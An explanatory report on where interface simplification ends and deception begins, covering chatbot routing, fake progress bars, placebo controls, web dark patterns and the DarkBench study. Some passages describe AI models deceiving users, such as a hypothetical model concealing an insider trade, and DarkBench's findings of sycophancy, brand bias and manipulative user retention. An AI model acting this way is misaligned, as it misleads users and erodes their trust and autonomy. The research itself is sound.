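# When AI assistant simplifications and interface framings become deception

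## What deception, manipulation and simplification mean here

An AI assistant is the whole product a person talks to when using a service such as ChatGPT. It includes a language model, which is a program that produces text one word or word fragment at a time, and the instructions, routing, stored answers and screen display around the model. The provider, the company that runs the assistant, keeps most of this out of sight, mostly for the good reason that few people could use the assistant otherwise. But some of what providers leave out or embellish gives users false beliefs, and some of those beliefs lead users to lose money, waste time or harm their health. Philosophers and researchers in human-computer interaction have long argued about where helpful omission ends and deception begins, and part of their disagreement is about what the word "deception" means.

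### One request, start to finish

Suppose someone in Germany orders a laptop online, regrets it, and types, "How long do I have to send it back?" A few seconds later a reply appears: "That's frustrating! You have 14 days from delivery."

Before the model processed the question, the software placed text from the provider in front of it. Users normally never see this text, which might include instructions such as "be warm" and "keep answers short". The buyer may take the lack of caveats to mean that none apply, when the model left them out because it was told to be brief.

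Software may also select which model answers. When OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it put several models behind an automatic router. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and cues such as "think hard about this". Once a user hit a usage limit, a mini version of each model took over. The arrangement has changed several times since. A later OpenAI help page says that on two paid plans the fast setting no longer switches to a higher thinking level by itself, though ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety. Defaults also change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* (2026) warned in October that some subscribers might find a different model in their preset for work tasks. None of this is secret. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head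 of ChatGPT, wrote that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. But a buyer who doesn't know that models change has no reason to ask.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how the model writes its answer. The text so far determines the model's internal state, which determines a score for every possible next fragment, and a rule, often partly random, selects one. The buyer sees the selected words but not the scores, so "14 days" looks the same whether the next-best answer scored almost as high or far lower.

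Shkolnikov gives an example in which a model appears to have done something it has not. A user tells the model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then later asks for the number. Suppose the game is replayed many times, with randomness switched off until the user asks for the number and switched on for the final reply. The number can differ between runs, although the model was in exactly the same state in every run up to that question. So when the model replied "DONE", it had not yet settled on the number it later reported. Similarly, when a model explains an earlier answer, the explanation may not describe how it produced that answer.

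To save money, some assistants answer common questions by reusing a saved answer to a similar question instead of running the model again. The buyer may then be reading text that the model wrote last month for somebody else, which is fine unless the rule or the shop's terms have changed since.

Finally, the display may stream text gradually or show a "thinking" label first. Providers design these impressions with care. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* says that a move to higher effort should feel as though the model is taking extra time, "not like you're switching to a different mode". That is a goal for what users feel, which may or may not match what the servers do.

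The buyer's beliefs about how the system works and what it is doing make up a mental model. The buyer probably pictures one machine that reads the question, knows the answer and types it. Nearly every part of that picture is wrong, but for most purposes the errors don't matter.

### Why hiding is not yet deceiving

Simplification means leaving out or rounding off detail so that a user can understand or act. The standard example is the "folder" on a computer desktop, which is really an entry in an index. The contents of a file "inside" it may be scattered across the disk. People who take the folder literally can still find and move their files without trouble. The simplification rarely misleads them, but it can when they delete a file and then sell the computer. Deleting often removes only the index entry, so the buyer may be able to recover the data.

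Showing users more of the system can also confuse them. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the GPT-5 router as a fix for the old menu of models, which he called a "very confusing mess". Many users then found the router opaque, as The Decoder noted when OpenAI moved automatic switching into a settings menu in 2026. By July, Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) described users again facing a jumble, this time of model names, reasoning levels and subscription tiers, and having to work out the right combination themselves.

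For interfaces, it is more useful to count hiding detail as deception only when it causes a false belief, since every screen leaves out some detail and would otherwise be deceptive. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) reports that some philosophers use a broader definition, under which keeping someone from learning a truth, say by hiding a section of the newspaper, is "negative deception". Critics answer that this produces ignorance, not error. A person who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is has not made the mistake of a person who thinks it is Riga.

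Leaving things out can still produce a false belief. According to UX Booth, when the phone has no connection, Instagram continues to look connected, stores each action on the phone and sends it later. The user believes that a "like" has gone out when it hasn't. That is harmless, but the same design might harm someone if it delayed a message confirming a hospital appointment.

The laptop answer works the same way. The 14-day right protects consumers who buy at a distance. For a private buyer, "14 days from delivery" is a good simplification. A buyer who ordered the machine for a business has no such legal right, and the same sentence may cost that person the price of the laptop. We therefore have to establish which false belief results and whether it is material, meaning whether knowing the truth would change what the user decides or does.

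Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. It overlaps with deception, but neither is simply a kind of the other. Manipulation does not require a false statement. For example, an assistant manipulates without misinforming if it answers a request to cancel a subscription with a true but guilt-inducing reminder of everything the user has confided to it. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Vladimir Krstić (2025) recounts that he started from the idea that deception is a kind of manipulation and then gave it up.

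A dark pattern is a design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, usually for the provider's gain. Northeastern University's *When the devices we speak to lie to us*, a summary of research on voice interfaces, uses the narrower term "deceptive design" for elements that deceive users into actions they may not have intended. Dark patterns also include designs that wear people down without misleading them, such as a cancel button buried four menus deep.

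### The dispute over intention

The business buyer has read "14 days" and believes it. On the traditional view, whether anyone deceived the buyer depends on what somebody meant to do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lying is usually defined as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Deception does not require a false statement, or any statement at all. Someone can deceive by saying something true that they chose for its false implication, or by packing a bag as if for a holiday. But deception requires that someone end up with a false belief, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie but not deception. This distinction matters for assistants because a pause or a progress bar can deceive users even though it is not a statement and therefore cannot be a lie.

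Traditional definitions of deceiving require intent. In the encyclopedia's test case, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul assumes the speaker will discuss C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers hold that Steffi has deceived Paul by accident, while many others reply that she has only misled him.

When an assistant misleads someone, it is hard to say whose intention would count. The model's own intentions are hard to establish. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters a model's apparent beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The provider is a better candidate because its staff have intentions, but they may have intended only that users like the answers. If raters prefer short, confident replies,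 and training on those ratings removes the caveats, the product will regularly leave people overconfident even though no one at the company wanted that.

Functional accounts fit this case better. They grew out of biology. Fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, for example, copy the mating flash of another genus and eat the males that respond, presumably without any intentions. In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) count a state as deceptive if it has the function of misinforming the target or keeping information from it, and does so. "Function" here means the effect that explains why the thing exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. The definition excludes honest error. A monkey that mistakes something for a predator and gives an alarm call misinforms the troop, but misinforming is not why such calls exist.

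Unlike most biologists, Artiga and Paternotte also don't require that the deceiver gain and the target lose. They cite white lies and the case of Yeroen, a chimpanzee who limped after a fight, but only when his rival was around. The limp looks deceptive whether or not it harmed the rival. Dropping this requirement leaves room for benevolent deception, which Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, define as deception aimed at benefiting the user as well as the developer.

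For AI systems, *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by the deceiver's gain, without requiring intention. A system's output is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the system's own, acts reasonably on it, and the action brings the system an actual or potential benefit. The paper therefore has to distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a system that lacks the information invents content. It treats a made-up citation that happens to please one user as an error, even though the system benefited that time. Such inventions become deception if they grow more likely where they benefit the system, recur in similar contexts, and demonstrably change what people believe and do.

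An intermediate definition keeps the word "intentionally" but infers intention from behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls an algorithm deceptive if it causes its target to accept something false but does not itself operate as though it were true.

From here on, this report defines deception as causing or sustaining a false belief, either by design or through a process that rewards the false belief. This is closest to the functional camp's definition. Deception is by design when a provider wants users to believe something untrue. The process can be training, or product tests that keep whichever version users rate highest, when the false belief helps earn the rating. A wrong date that the model picked up from a bad web page is only an error.

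The main drawback of this definition is that an outsider who sees only one misleading answer cannot tell whether it came from chance or a trained habit. In Shkolnikov's example, a system produces a fixed pair of sentences about whether it will trade on insider information and whether it will admit this to the user, choosing each "will" or "will not" by coin toss. A quarter of the time, it trades and conceals the trade. The concealment was not selected for any benefit it brings, so the working definition rightly excludes it. A single screenshot therefore almost never proves deception under this definition, and proof has to come from the provider's records or a pattern over many cases.

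To find such a pattern, Shkolnikov suggests comparing falsehoods that bring some benefit with falsehoods that don't. Denying a trade that took place protects the gains, while confessing to a trade that never happened protects nothing, so a system that favours only the profitable falsehood is probably responding to the profit. One could check the laptop answers similarly. If the errors are overconfident about as often as underconfident, they look like noise. If nearly all of them are overconfident, something in the training favours that, although it might be imitation of confident human writing rather than any benefit from misleading people.

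The definition also does not assign blame. Shkolnikov compares a model that reproduces a deceptive pattern from its training or instructions to a person reading out a misleading script. The listener is deceived, but somebody else devised the strategy. The definition covers both a fake progress bar and a fraud, so calling something deception does not by itself condemn it.

### Danaher's three kinds

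*Robot Betrayal*, by the philosopher John Danaher, sorts cases of deception by what the false belief is about. For Danaher, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates people's expectations of such signals, and this serves an ulterior end, either the robot's or a third party's. Danaher was writing about machines with bodies, but the definition covers speech, and the third party is easy to identify for an assistant. Danaher also asks whose motives the signals really serve, and calls this the "Cyrano de Bergerac" question, after the play in which one man writes another's love letters.

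External state deception concerns the world outside the machine. Danaher's example is a diagnostic robot that misrepresents a patient's health to sell unnecessary treatment. The unqualified "14 days" answer also counts, provided that the assistant left out the exception because it was rewarded for plain answers. Danaher sees nothing philosophically special about this kind of deception and would hold robots to the same standards as people.

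In superficial state deception, a machine appears to have a capacity or inner state that it lacks. An assistant saying "That's frustrating!" would be an example if nothing in the system feels anything. The sociologist Sherry Turkle objects to such displays because "simulated feeling is never feeling". Danaher argues that they are usually not deceptive. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, he reasons, so behaviour is the best evidence anyone has, even about a spouse, and whether something has biological tissue or a brain should not override that evidence. On his view, people are therefore justified in treating a machine's care as real if it behaves consistently and completely as if it cares. The display would be deceptive only if it conflicted with the machine's other behaviour.

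That argument looks weaker for language models than for the robots Danaher had in mind. A model trained on human writing will produce sympathetic phrases whether or not it feels any sympathy, so the phrases are poor evidence. Its signals also conflict, but users rarely see this. In the secret-number game, "DONE" suggests that the model has already chosen a number, and only the replays, which ordinary users don't run, show otherwise.

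Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or state that the machine has. Danaher considers this the most serious kind of deception, a form of betrayal, and gives the example of a robot that turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. An assistant does something similar when a smaller model takes over after a usage limit and the screen doesn't change. OpenAI partly fixed this soon after GPT-5's launch. The Decoder reported that users could now see which model had produced an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button, which helps those who already suspect a switch and know to look there.

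## Interface deceptions meant to help the user

A progress bar that runs on a timer gives users a false belief about what the software is doing, whereas a desktop folder only hides detail. Designers have built such deceptions for decades, often to keep people calm or help them persevere, but have seldom discussed them openly. According to Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*, the computer scientist Eytan Adar collected hundreds of examples, beginning with 1960s telephone exchanges that put some callers through to a wrong number instead of signalling a fault.

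### The 2013 framework

Adar wrote up the idea with Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan of Microsoft Research. They argue against the industrial designer Dieter Rams's maxim that "good design is honest". They say that deception is common throughout human-computer interaction, and that researchers have focused on eliminating the malicious kind while ignoring the useful kind. They quote Cockton, who wrote in 2004 that the field's goal is to deliver value, where older disciplines delivered truth.

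Their definition of benevolent deception depends on whether the deception is meant to help both the company and the user, so a deception can qualify even if the company profits from it or the user gets no benefit. *Computationally Mediated Pro-Social Deception* (Van Kleek, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2016) describes the same work as documenting manipulations of users' mental models that do benefit both sides. This is a stronger claim, and it needs evidence that both sides benefited.

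The framework takes its structure from criminology, as does *Other-oriented Robot Deception* (Shim and Arkin, 2016), which breaks a deception into motive, method and opportunity. For example, a progress bar may advance smoothly while the real task stops and starts. The motive is to keep the user from worrying, the opportunity is that the user cannot see the task itself, and the method is an animation that moves steadily regardless of the task's progress. Separating motive from method shows why nobody can judge a deception by looking at the screen, because a company that wanted to hide how slow its product was could use exactly the same animation.

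The examples serve different purposes. Some cover up a failure, as when Netflix substitutes generic recommendations for personal ones. Others ease people into a new technology. Waddell, in *Why Some Apps Use Fake Progress Bars*, mentions the artificial static that Skype plays in quiet moments so that callers don't think the call has dropped. Some deceptions get users to behave in ways that help the software work. Speech recognition can work better on normal speech than on the halting kind people use with computers, so designers make the software sound more human than it is. Others are meant to comfort or encourage users, such as buttons that do nothing and amusement park signs that overstate how long the queue is.

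When Waddell asked when a deception stops being benevolent, Adar gave three rules. Designers should prefer a solution that doesn't deceive, the deception should measurably improve the product, and users should prefer the deceptive version if asked. The last rule is awkward to apply because asking users reveals the deception, so designers usually have to answer for them.

### Buttons, bars and a rehabilitation robot

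New York City has deactivated more than 2,500 of its crossing buttons but left up the signs that tell pedestrians to press them, according to the Prindle Institute (2016), citing The New York Times. 99% Invisible's *User Illusion* reports that removing the buttons would cost millions. Any comfort they give is therefore a by-product of saving money, not the reason the city installed them. Some "close door" buttons in lifts work, some don't, and many respond only to a key that firefighters or maintenance workers carry. Dummy office thermostats are a clearer case of deception by design, since somebody has to decide to install a control that does nothing.

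The psychologist Ellen Langer, who pioneered the idea of an "illusion of control", told CNN's *Illusion of control* that placebo buttons have a psychological effect. But *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants in which people given a choice that made no real difference rarely felt more likely to get the outcome they wanted. Choosing between equivalent lottery tickets differs somewhat from pressing a button at a pedestrian crossing, and a button might calm someone without making them expect a better outcome. Still, the result removes one of the main reasons to expect placebo buttons to help.

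Progress bars have a better record, although that record began with honest ones. 99% Invisible's *Wait Wait Tell Me* recounts how a graduate student named Myers found that bars showing how much of a task the computer had completed made people less anxious, and published the finding in 1985. But computers slow down unpredictably, and a bar that raced ahead and then stalled felt like a broken promise. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, Harrison, Yeo and Hudson later proposed a bar that holds back some early progress and releases it later, so that the process seems to speed up towards the end.

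The most extreme cases are progress bars with no connection to the task. *Truth, Lies and Progress Bars* (Sticka, 2025) describes one from security software that advanced every few seconds by a fraction of its previous step, whatever the computer was doing. If the first step is 40% and each later step is half the one before, the bar reaches 60%, then 70%, then 75%, and keeps approaching 80% without getting there. When the job finishes, the bar jumps to 100%. This is harmless if the installation works, but if the installation freezes, the user keeps waiting because the bar is still moving.

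Adar's clearest example involves people recovering from an arm injury, who often have a mental block about how far they can move. In Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me*, Adar imagines a patient who managed 10 degrees yesterday and has just managed 10 again. The robot displays 9, so the patient thinks a little more must be possible, tries harder and reaches 11. Researchers have built a version that under-reports how hard the patient is pushing. The false belief itself is meant to help the patient recover, which makes this a much stronger case than a dead button. It is also riskier, because a patient might use the same number to decide when to stop.

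### What happened when researchers tested shams

Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, gave people a Twitter feed with a slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts were. In one version, the slider randomised the feed instead. Across an interview study and an online study, viewers were more satisfied when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. Many also took responsibility when the feed didn't match what they had asked for. This is a drawback of the fake slider, since people who blame themselves for a broken control have no reason to complain or look for a better one.

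The original effect was large, about one point on a seven-point scale. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), including Vaccaro, investigated its cause in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. Users may have seen a better feed because they expected one. Or they may have just enjoyed clicking, or liked having a control available even if they never used it. Shuffling might even have improved the feed by turning up more surprising posts, in which case the control was not purely a placebo.

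To separate these explanations, they assigned 762 people from a random sample of US households to one of five versions of a feed. Two groups had no controls and saw posts in either chronological or random order. Two had a popularity slider, which worked for one group and was a sham for the other. The last group had a button that only swapped the first two threads, so people could take an action but had almost no control over the feed. Everyone browsed for 60 seconds and then rated the feed.

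Satisfaction barely differed between groups. The widest gap, between people with a working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no control, was about 0.13 points on the earlier study's scale, and the data were compatible with no effect. Most participants ignored the controls. Of the 226 people with the sham slider, 64 used it, and using it raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Satisfaction rose slightly along with that feeling, as the expectations explanation predicts. The other explanations got little support.

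Low use can't fully explain the small effect. In follow-up experiments with 123 regular Twitter users, people used the sham slider in 24 of 40 sessions, and the effect was still small. The follow-up groups were small, and using a test feed for a minute is very different from using a real one for months. But the 2018 result came from a convenience sample of Twitter users, so the newer estimate is probably the better guide to how a sham control would affect people in general.

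*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments on a sham that consisted only of a description. In the first, 369 people solved word puzzles. The researchers told a third of them that an AI would read their state from a webcam and choose puzzles to suit them, another third that the difficulty would adapt to their mistakes, and the rest that they would get no support. The puzzles did not adapt for anyone. Those who believed they had the AI's help expected to do better and were still optimistic after the puzzles, but their error rates did not differ significantly from everyone else's. In the second experiment, 100 people worked both with and without the supposed webcam AI. They rated their own performance higher with it, but their error rate again did not change significantly.

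Kosch and colleagues also found that people with higher expectations solved more puzzles. This may be because people who are good at word puzzles expect to do well at them. The description raised expectations without detectably reducing errors, so there is little sign that believing in the AI helped.

This is a problem for Adar's second rule, because a company that checked whether its sham AI "measurably improved" the product by asking users how well they had done would have concluded that it had. Kosch and colleagues recommend comparing new systems against a sham, as drug trials do, because otherwise researchers may credit the technology with an effect of its description. A company that wants to justify a benevolent deception faces the same problem. Satisfaction ratings can show that users enjoyed the false belief, but to show that it helped them, the company would have to measure something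 the belief can't inflate, such as errors, money or recovered movement.

Shim and Arkin measured both kinds of outcome in a setting closer to care. They recruited 34 adults aged 58 to 95 to sort pills into weekly organisers, a common exercise for people with Parkinson's disease. While sorting, participants listened to a recording of letters that stopped without warning ten times, and each time they had to name the third letter from the end. Each participant got feedback from a small humanoid robot in one round and from a coloured screen in another. Half the participants always got honest feedback. The rest could get a happy gesture from the robot or a green light from the screen for a wrong answer, once they had made more than two mistakes.

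The deceived group averaged 5.33 correct answers and the honest group 6.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. The deceived group reported less frustration, time pressure and effort, which Shim and Arkin read as a sign that people were more engaged. But people were rating how hard they had worked, and the deceived group may have tried less because they thought they were doing well. Trying less would be a harm in rehabilitation, where the exercise is the treatment. With about 17 people in each group, the study is too small to show which reading is right.

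The researchers had told participants that their pay depended on their score, so a false green light also misled them about what they were earning, although everybody received the maximum in the end. The robot gave false feedback only about letters, but if a care assistant praised someone for sorting actual pills incorrectly, the person might take the wrong medicine.

### Which benefits need the false belief

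Adar's first rule is to prefer honest solutions, which means checking whether users could get the same benefit while knowing the truth. In many of these examples, they could. Callers who hear Skype's static correctly conclude that the line is still open, but a small "connected" light could show them the same thing. Designers can build a feed slider that works, and in Hsu and colleagues' experiment, users were about as happy with the working slider as with the fake one. Most people look at a progress bar to find out how long they will have to wait, so they need an accurate one.

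The University of Waterloo's *Is honesty always the best policy in design?* explains that Rams thought of dishonesty as a shortcut, a way to get users to accept a product without the painstaking work of making it good. That description fits the security software well, because its engineers wrote an animation when they could have counted the installation steps.

The rehabilitation robot's deception is harder to replace, because a patient who knows that the display subtracts a degree will add it back. But Pacific Standard also mentions personal trainers who cover the treadmill's speed display so that clients run faster than they believed they could. The cover withholds the number without falsifying it, and the client can see it and agree to it. This might get around the same mental block. Shim and Arkin compared false feedback with true feedback but not with no feedback, so their experiment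 can't show whether false feedback works better than hiding the score.

Even placebos don't always depend on deception. Hsu and colleagues note that open-label placebos can help patients who know what they are taking, and that the American Medical Association prohibits giving placebos without the patient's informed consent.

In some cases the false belief clearly changed what people did. Around 2014 the dating site OkCupid showed some users high compatibility scores regardless of their real scores. These users were almost twice as likely as people who saw low scores to start a conversation and keep it going. The site got more activity, but a user who spent three weeks getting to know a poor match may have wanted the real score.

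### Who decides that the user is better off

The designer usually decides, with little evidence, whether a deception helps the user. Adar once built a bargaining game in which the software compared two players' encrypted bids. The comparison was so quick that players felt let down, so he added an animation that filled the screen with asterisks. Players then seemed more delighted and perhaps more confident, he told Waddell, but the researchers never formally tested this.

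The American tax program TurboTax showed users an animation of its final checks, which Waddell and a colleague found was the same for every user. A spokesperson for Intuit, which makes TurboTax, said such design elements were there for customers' "peace of mind". Waddell points out that they also make the tax code look as forbidding as possible just before the program asks for 50 or 100 dollars. Customers may well have felt calmer, but they might also have wanted to know, before paying, that the work was less laborious than it looked.

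*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) argues that deception harms people when it reduces their chance to pursue what they themselves consider a good life, which is the core of the paternalism objection. The paper gives the example of an older adult who accepts a monitoring system because someone has hidden how much it records. The monitoring might keep that person safer, but the deception takes away the chance to refuse it or to find less intrusive help.

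People seem to resent being managed like this, at least by other people. Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg studied "paternalistic" lies, which the liar only assumes the other person would want. Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie* gives the example of an oncologist who softens a prognosis without knowing whether the patient wants candour. *Paternalistic lies* reports that, in seven studies with 2,260 participants, people appreciated lies that clearly benefited them but penalised paternalistic ones. They doubted the liar's intentions, felt the lie violated their autonomy and thought the liar had misjudged what they wanted. They objected even when the lie got them the outcome they preferred. Explaining the good intentions repaired only some of the damage.

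In UX Magazine's *How Deceptive Is Your Persuasive Design*, Chris Nodder suggests that deceiving people is acceptable if it serves their best interests or if they have implicitly consented. The first condition hardly answers the objection about who gets to say what those interests are. Consent is more promising. Adar told Vice that it would be ethically questionable for Google Maps to show someone false travel times, unasked, to make them punctual, but probably more acceptable if that person had asked for it. However, people who have asked know about the deception, which makes it closer to a setting than a trick, though they may play along, as people do when they set their watch five minutes fast.

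Some people can't give that kind of consent. A home for older people in Düsseldorf has a bus stop outside that no bus serves. Residents with dementia who wander off sit there until somebody gently invites them back in. Asking them beforehand would be difficult, and the alternative may be a police search. *When, if ever, and under which circumstances, is deception performed by affective systems acceptable* reproduces guidance for machines in similar situations. The guidance requires that the deception benefit the person deceived, not the machine, and that an external authority certify the designer's justification, which at least moves the decision away from the company selling the product.

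The older adults in Shim and Arkin's study were undecided about whether a robot should deceive people to help them. On a five-point scale, their average agreement was 3.24 with the statement that a robot may hide or misrepresent information to help people, and exactly 3.0 with the statement that it should always be honest. Acceptance of deception rose slightly when the question named a specific situation. This suggests that a general permission to deceive users for their own good would be hard to justify by what users want.

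Discovery does further harm, because a benevolent deception works only on people who trust the system. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) looks at displays that show other drivers what an automated car is about to do. Its game-theoretic analysis finds situations in which a misleading display could, in theory, make it safer for a human driver to turn left across the car's path. But among participants who had little trust in the display, using it made the encounter less efficient. A driver who discovers that one display was misleading has good reason to doubt the next, even if it is accurate.

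## Dark patterns, from websites to chatbots

Researchers have stronger evidence about dark patterns, which usually serve the provider, than about benevolent deceptions. They have counted dark patterns on thousands of websites and run large randomised experiments to test whether the patterns work. Both kinds of study are harder with chatbots, because chatbots write new text for every user.

### From a name to a count

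Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010, on a website about "tricks" that get people to buy or sign up for things they didn't mean to. One of the 12 types it listed was confirmshaming, or wording the "no" option so that people feel bad about choosing it, as in "No thanks, I'd rather pay more".

Researchers, regulators and lawmakers then defined the term in their own ways. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) compared 19 definitions and found no element common to all of them. Ten mention neither a benefit to the company nor a harm to the user, and eight leave out the designer's role. The paper also reports that critics had begun to dismiss the subject as handwringing about practices that are unsavoury but common in ordinary shops.

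*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) reported the first large count of dark patterns. The researchers wrote a program that visited about 11,000 English-language shopping sites. On each site it opened product pages, put items in the basket and went on towards the checkout, and in total it saved about 13 million pieces of text. The researchers removed duplicates, used an algorithm to group similar wording, read through the groups, and visited the sites where the suspicious wording appeared.

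"Dark Patterns at Scale", a study of about 11,000 shopping sites, found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of them, or about 11%. The most common were warnings of low stock (632), countdown timers (393) and messages about what other shoppers were doing (313). The true number is probably higher, because the method missed patterns that relied on colour or layout.

Mathur and colleagues identify five traits of dark patterns. A design can be asymmetric, making one choice harder to see or reach than another. It can be covert, influencing users in ways they don't notice. It can also be deceptive, hide information until late in the process, or restrict the available choices. A dark pattern may have several of these traits, and it need not be deceptive.

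To find outright deception, the program returned to sites with changing messages every four hours for five days. A "last chance" timer was false if the offer continued after it ran out. The researchers confirmed 234 deceptive instances on 183 sites, about one in eight of the patterns they had found. They could check only some types of pattern this way, so the real share may be larger. The crawl could not measure whether fake timers made anyone buy anything.

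### What the tricks do to sign-ups

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested dark patterns on people. They told American adults taking a privacy survey that the survey had identified them as especially worried about privacy, and that the researchers had therefore signed them up for a data protection plan, which would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. Participants could accept or decline, and the researchers randomly varied how hard it was to decline.

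In the slide presentation *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Strahilevitz (2022) reports that 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of participants shown mild dark patterns and 42% of those shown aggressive ones. The mild version marked "accept" as recommended, and to decline, participants had to click "other options" and then state that they did not wish to protect their data. The aggressive version added more screens with ten-second timers, then a last prompt on which "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

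The aggressive version also annoyed people. About 11% of participants quit the survey, compared with 1.5% in the mild version, and twice as many expressed anger. The mild version more than doubled sign-ups without meaningful backlash, so a company that watches for complaints would have little reason to remove it.

A second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested tricks separately and varied the price. Raising the monthly fee from $8.99 to $38.99 lowered acceptance only from 19.8% to 17.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with less education were more susceptible: dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among those with at most a high school diploma, and from 17.8% to 22% among graduates.

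The researchers also asked half the participants whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan, a double negative. A third said yes, which signed them up, but only half of them knew afterwards that they had accepted. This is unusually direct evidence of deception because the researchers measured the false belief itself, which would have led to a bill in a real shop.

Nobody in these experiments paid for a plan, and people may click through a survey more carelessly than a purchase. Field evidence is consistent with their results, however. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) gave people a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie banners they saw while browsing. In their preliminary results, hiding options behind an extra click had the largest effect, and purely visual tricks had smaller ones.

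### When there is no button to inspect

All this research relied on designs that stay the same. Thousands of shops use nearly identical phrases, so an algorithm can group the phrases. An experimenter can show one version of a button to half the participants and another to the rest. Strahilevitz proposes a symmetry test for regulators, under which a site that displays "Are you sure?" when people decline an offer should also display it when they accept. Anyone can check this by trying both options.

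Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to pay for it or for a rival's product. A comparison table on a website would look the same to every visitor, and the rival could complain about it. The assistant instead writes its comparison on the spot, drawing on what the user has told it. One user may get a fair summary and the next a sales pitch. A model update could change both answers, and perhaps nobody at the company wrote or read either one.

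Researchers therefore have to collect many replies and estimate how often the steering occurs. They also need a person or program to decide which replies count as steering.

### DarkBench

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made the first such estimate in *DarkBench*. They defined six patterns and wrote prompts by hand to draw out each one. Language models then generated more prompts in the same style, which the researchers reviewed and sometimes reworded. They put the resulting 660 prompts to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral and collected one reply per prompt from each model, 9,240 in all.

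Three of the tested models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then each judged every reply by answering yes-or-no questions about whether the patterns were present. The table shows the share of replies that each judge flagged.

| Pattern | Typical prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking (changing a text's meaning) | Rephrase a claim that traditional news outlets are obsolete | 79% | 66% | 49% |
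| User retention | A lonely user asks for company | 77% | 73% | 49% |
| Harmful generation | Write a doctor's essay praising starvation diets | 55% | 50% | 56% |
| Anthropomorphism | Describe how you handle stress | 35% | 40% | 18% |
| Brand bias | Name the most advanced AI model | 29% | 19% | 15% |
| Sycophancy | A user suspects that someone is hiding the flat Earth | 13% | 8% | 4% |
| Average | | 48% | 43% | 32% |

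The paper's main result, that dark patterns appeared in 48% of conversations, is based only on GPT-4o's judgements. When Claude judged the same replies, the figure was 32%. The researchers designed the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so neither figure estimates how often ordinary users encounter them.

Three people also labelled 1,680 of the replies. The researchers compared these labels with the judges' using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.96 on harmful generation but only 0.42, its lowest score, on sneaking, which was the most common pattern in the headline results.

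Differences between models look more robust. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rates ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, and Anthropic's models had the lowest rates under every judge. Kran and colleagues suggest the rates may reflect each company's values and policies. But they tested models without the private instructions that providers add in their products, which could make an assistant behave better or worse than the model alone.

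### What a flagged reply leaves out

No users took part in DarkBench, so a flagged reply shows only that a judge thought the text fit a description. It doesn't show that anyone came to believe something false or did something they would regret. The double-negative experiment, by contrast, measured both what people did and what they thought they had done.

Some of the descriptions are also broad. Kran and colleagues define dark patterns as manipulating people into acting against their intentions, but the lonely user in a typical retention prompt has asked for company. The judges only had to decide whether the reply tried to foster a sense of friendship that might lead to more use. In one example, a user asks to talk every day and Llama 3 70B agrees with delight. The researchers treat this as a dark pattern and prefer the reply from Claude 3 Opus, which declines to commit to daily talks. But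 Claude also claims to "really enjoy" such conversations, which is at least as questionable.

Harmful generation fits the definition even less well. Someone who asks for an essay in favour of starvation diets and gets one may come to harm, but the chatbot has not steered them towards it. Whether anthropomorphism fits depends on context. A chatbot that answers in character when asked how it copes with stress may harm a user looking for a therapist, but not one playing a game.

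Kran and colleagues anticipate some of this. They accept that human-like chatbots can comfort lonely people and help them open up, but they worry that users may trust such a chatbot too much, rely on it instead of a professional, or keep talking because its empathy seems real. They therefore call anthropomorphism a dark pattern "when used irresponsibly". This is sensible, but the instructions to the judges did not include that condition. The judges had to flag any reply that presented the chatbot as a person and might misinform the user.

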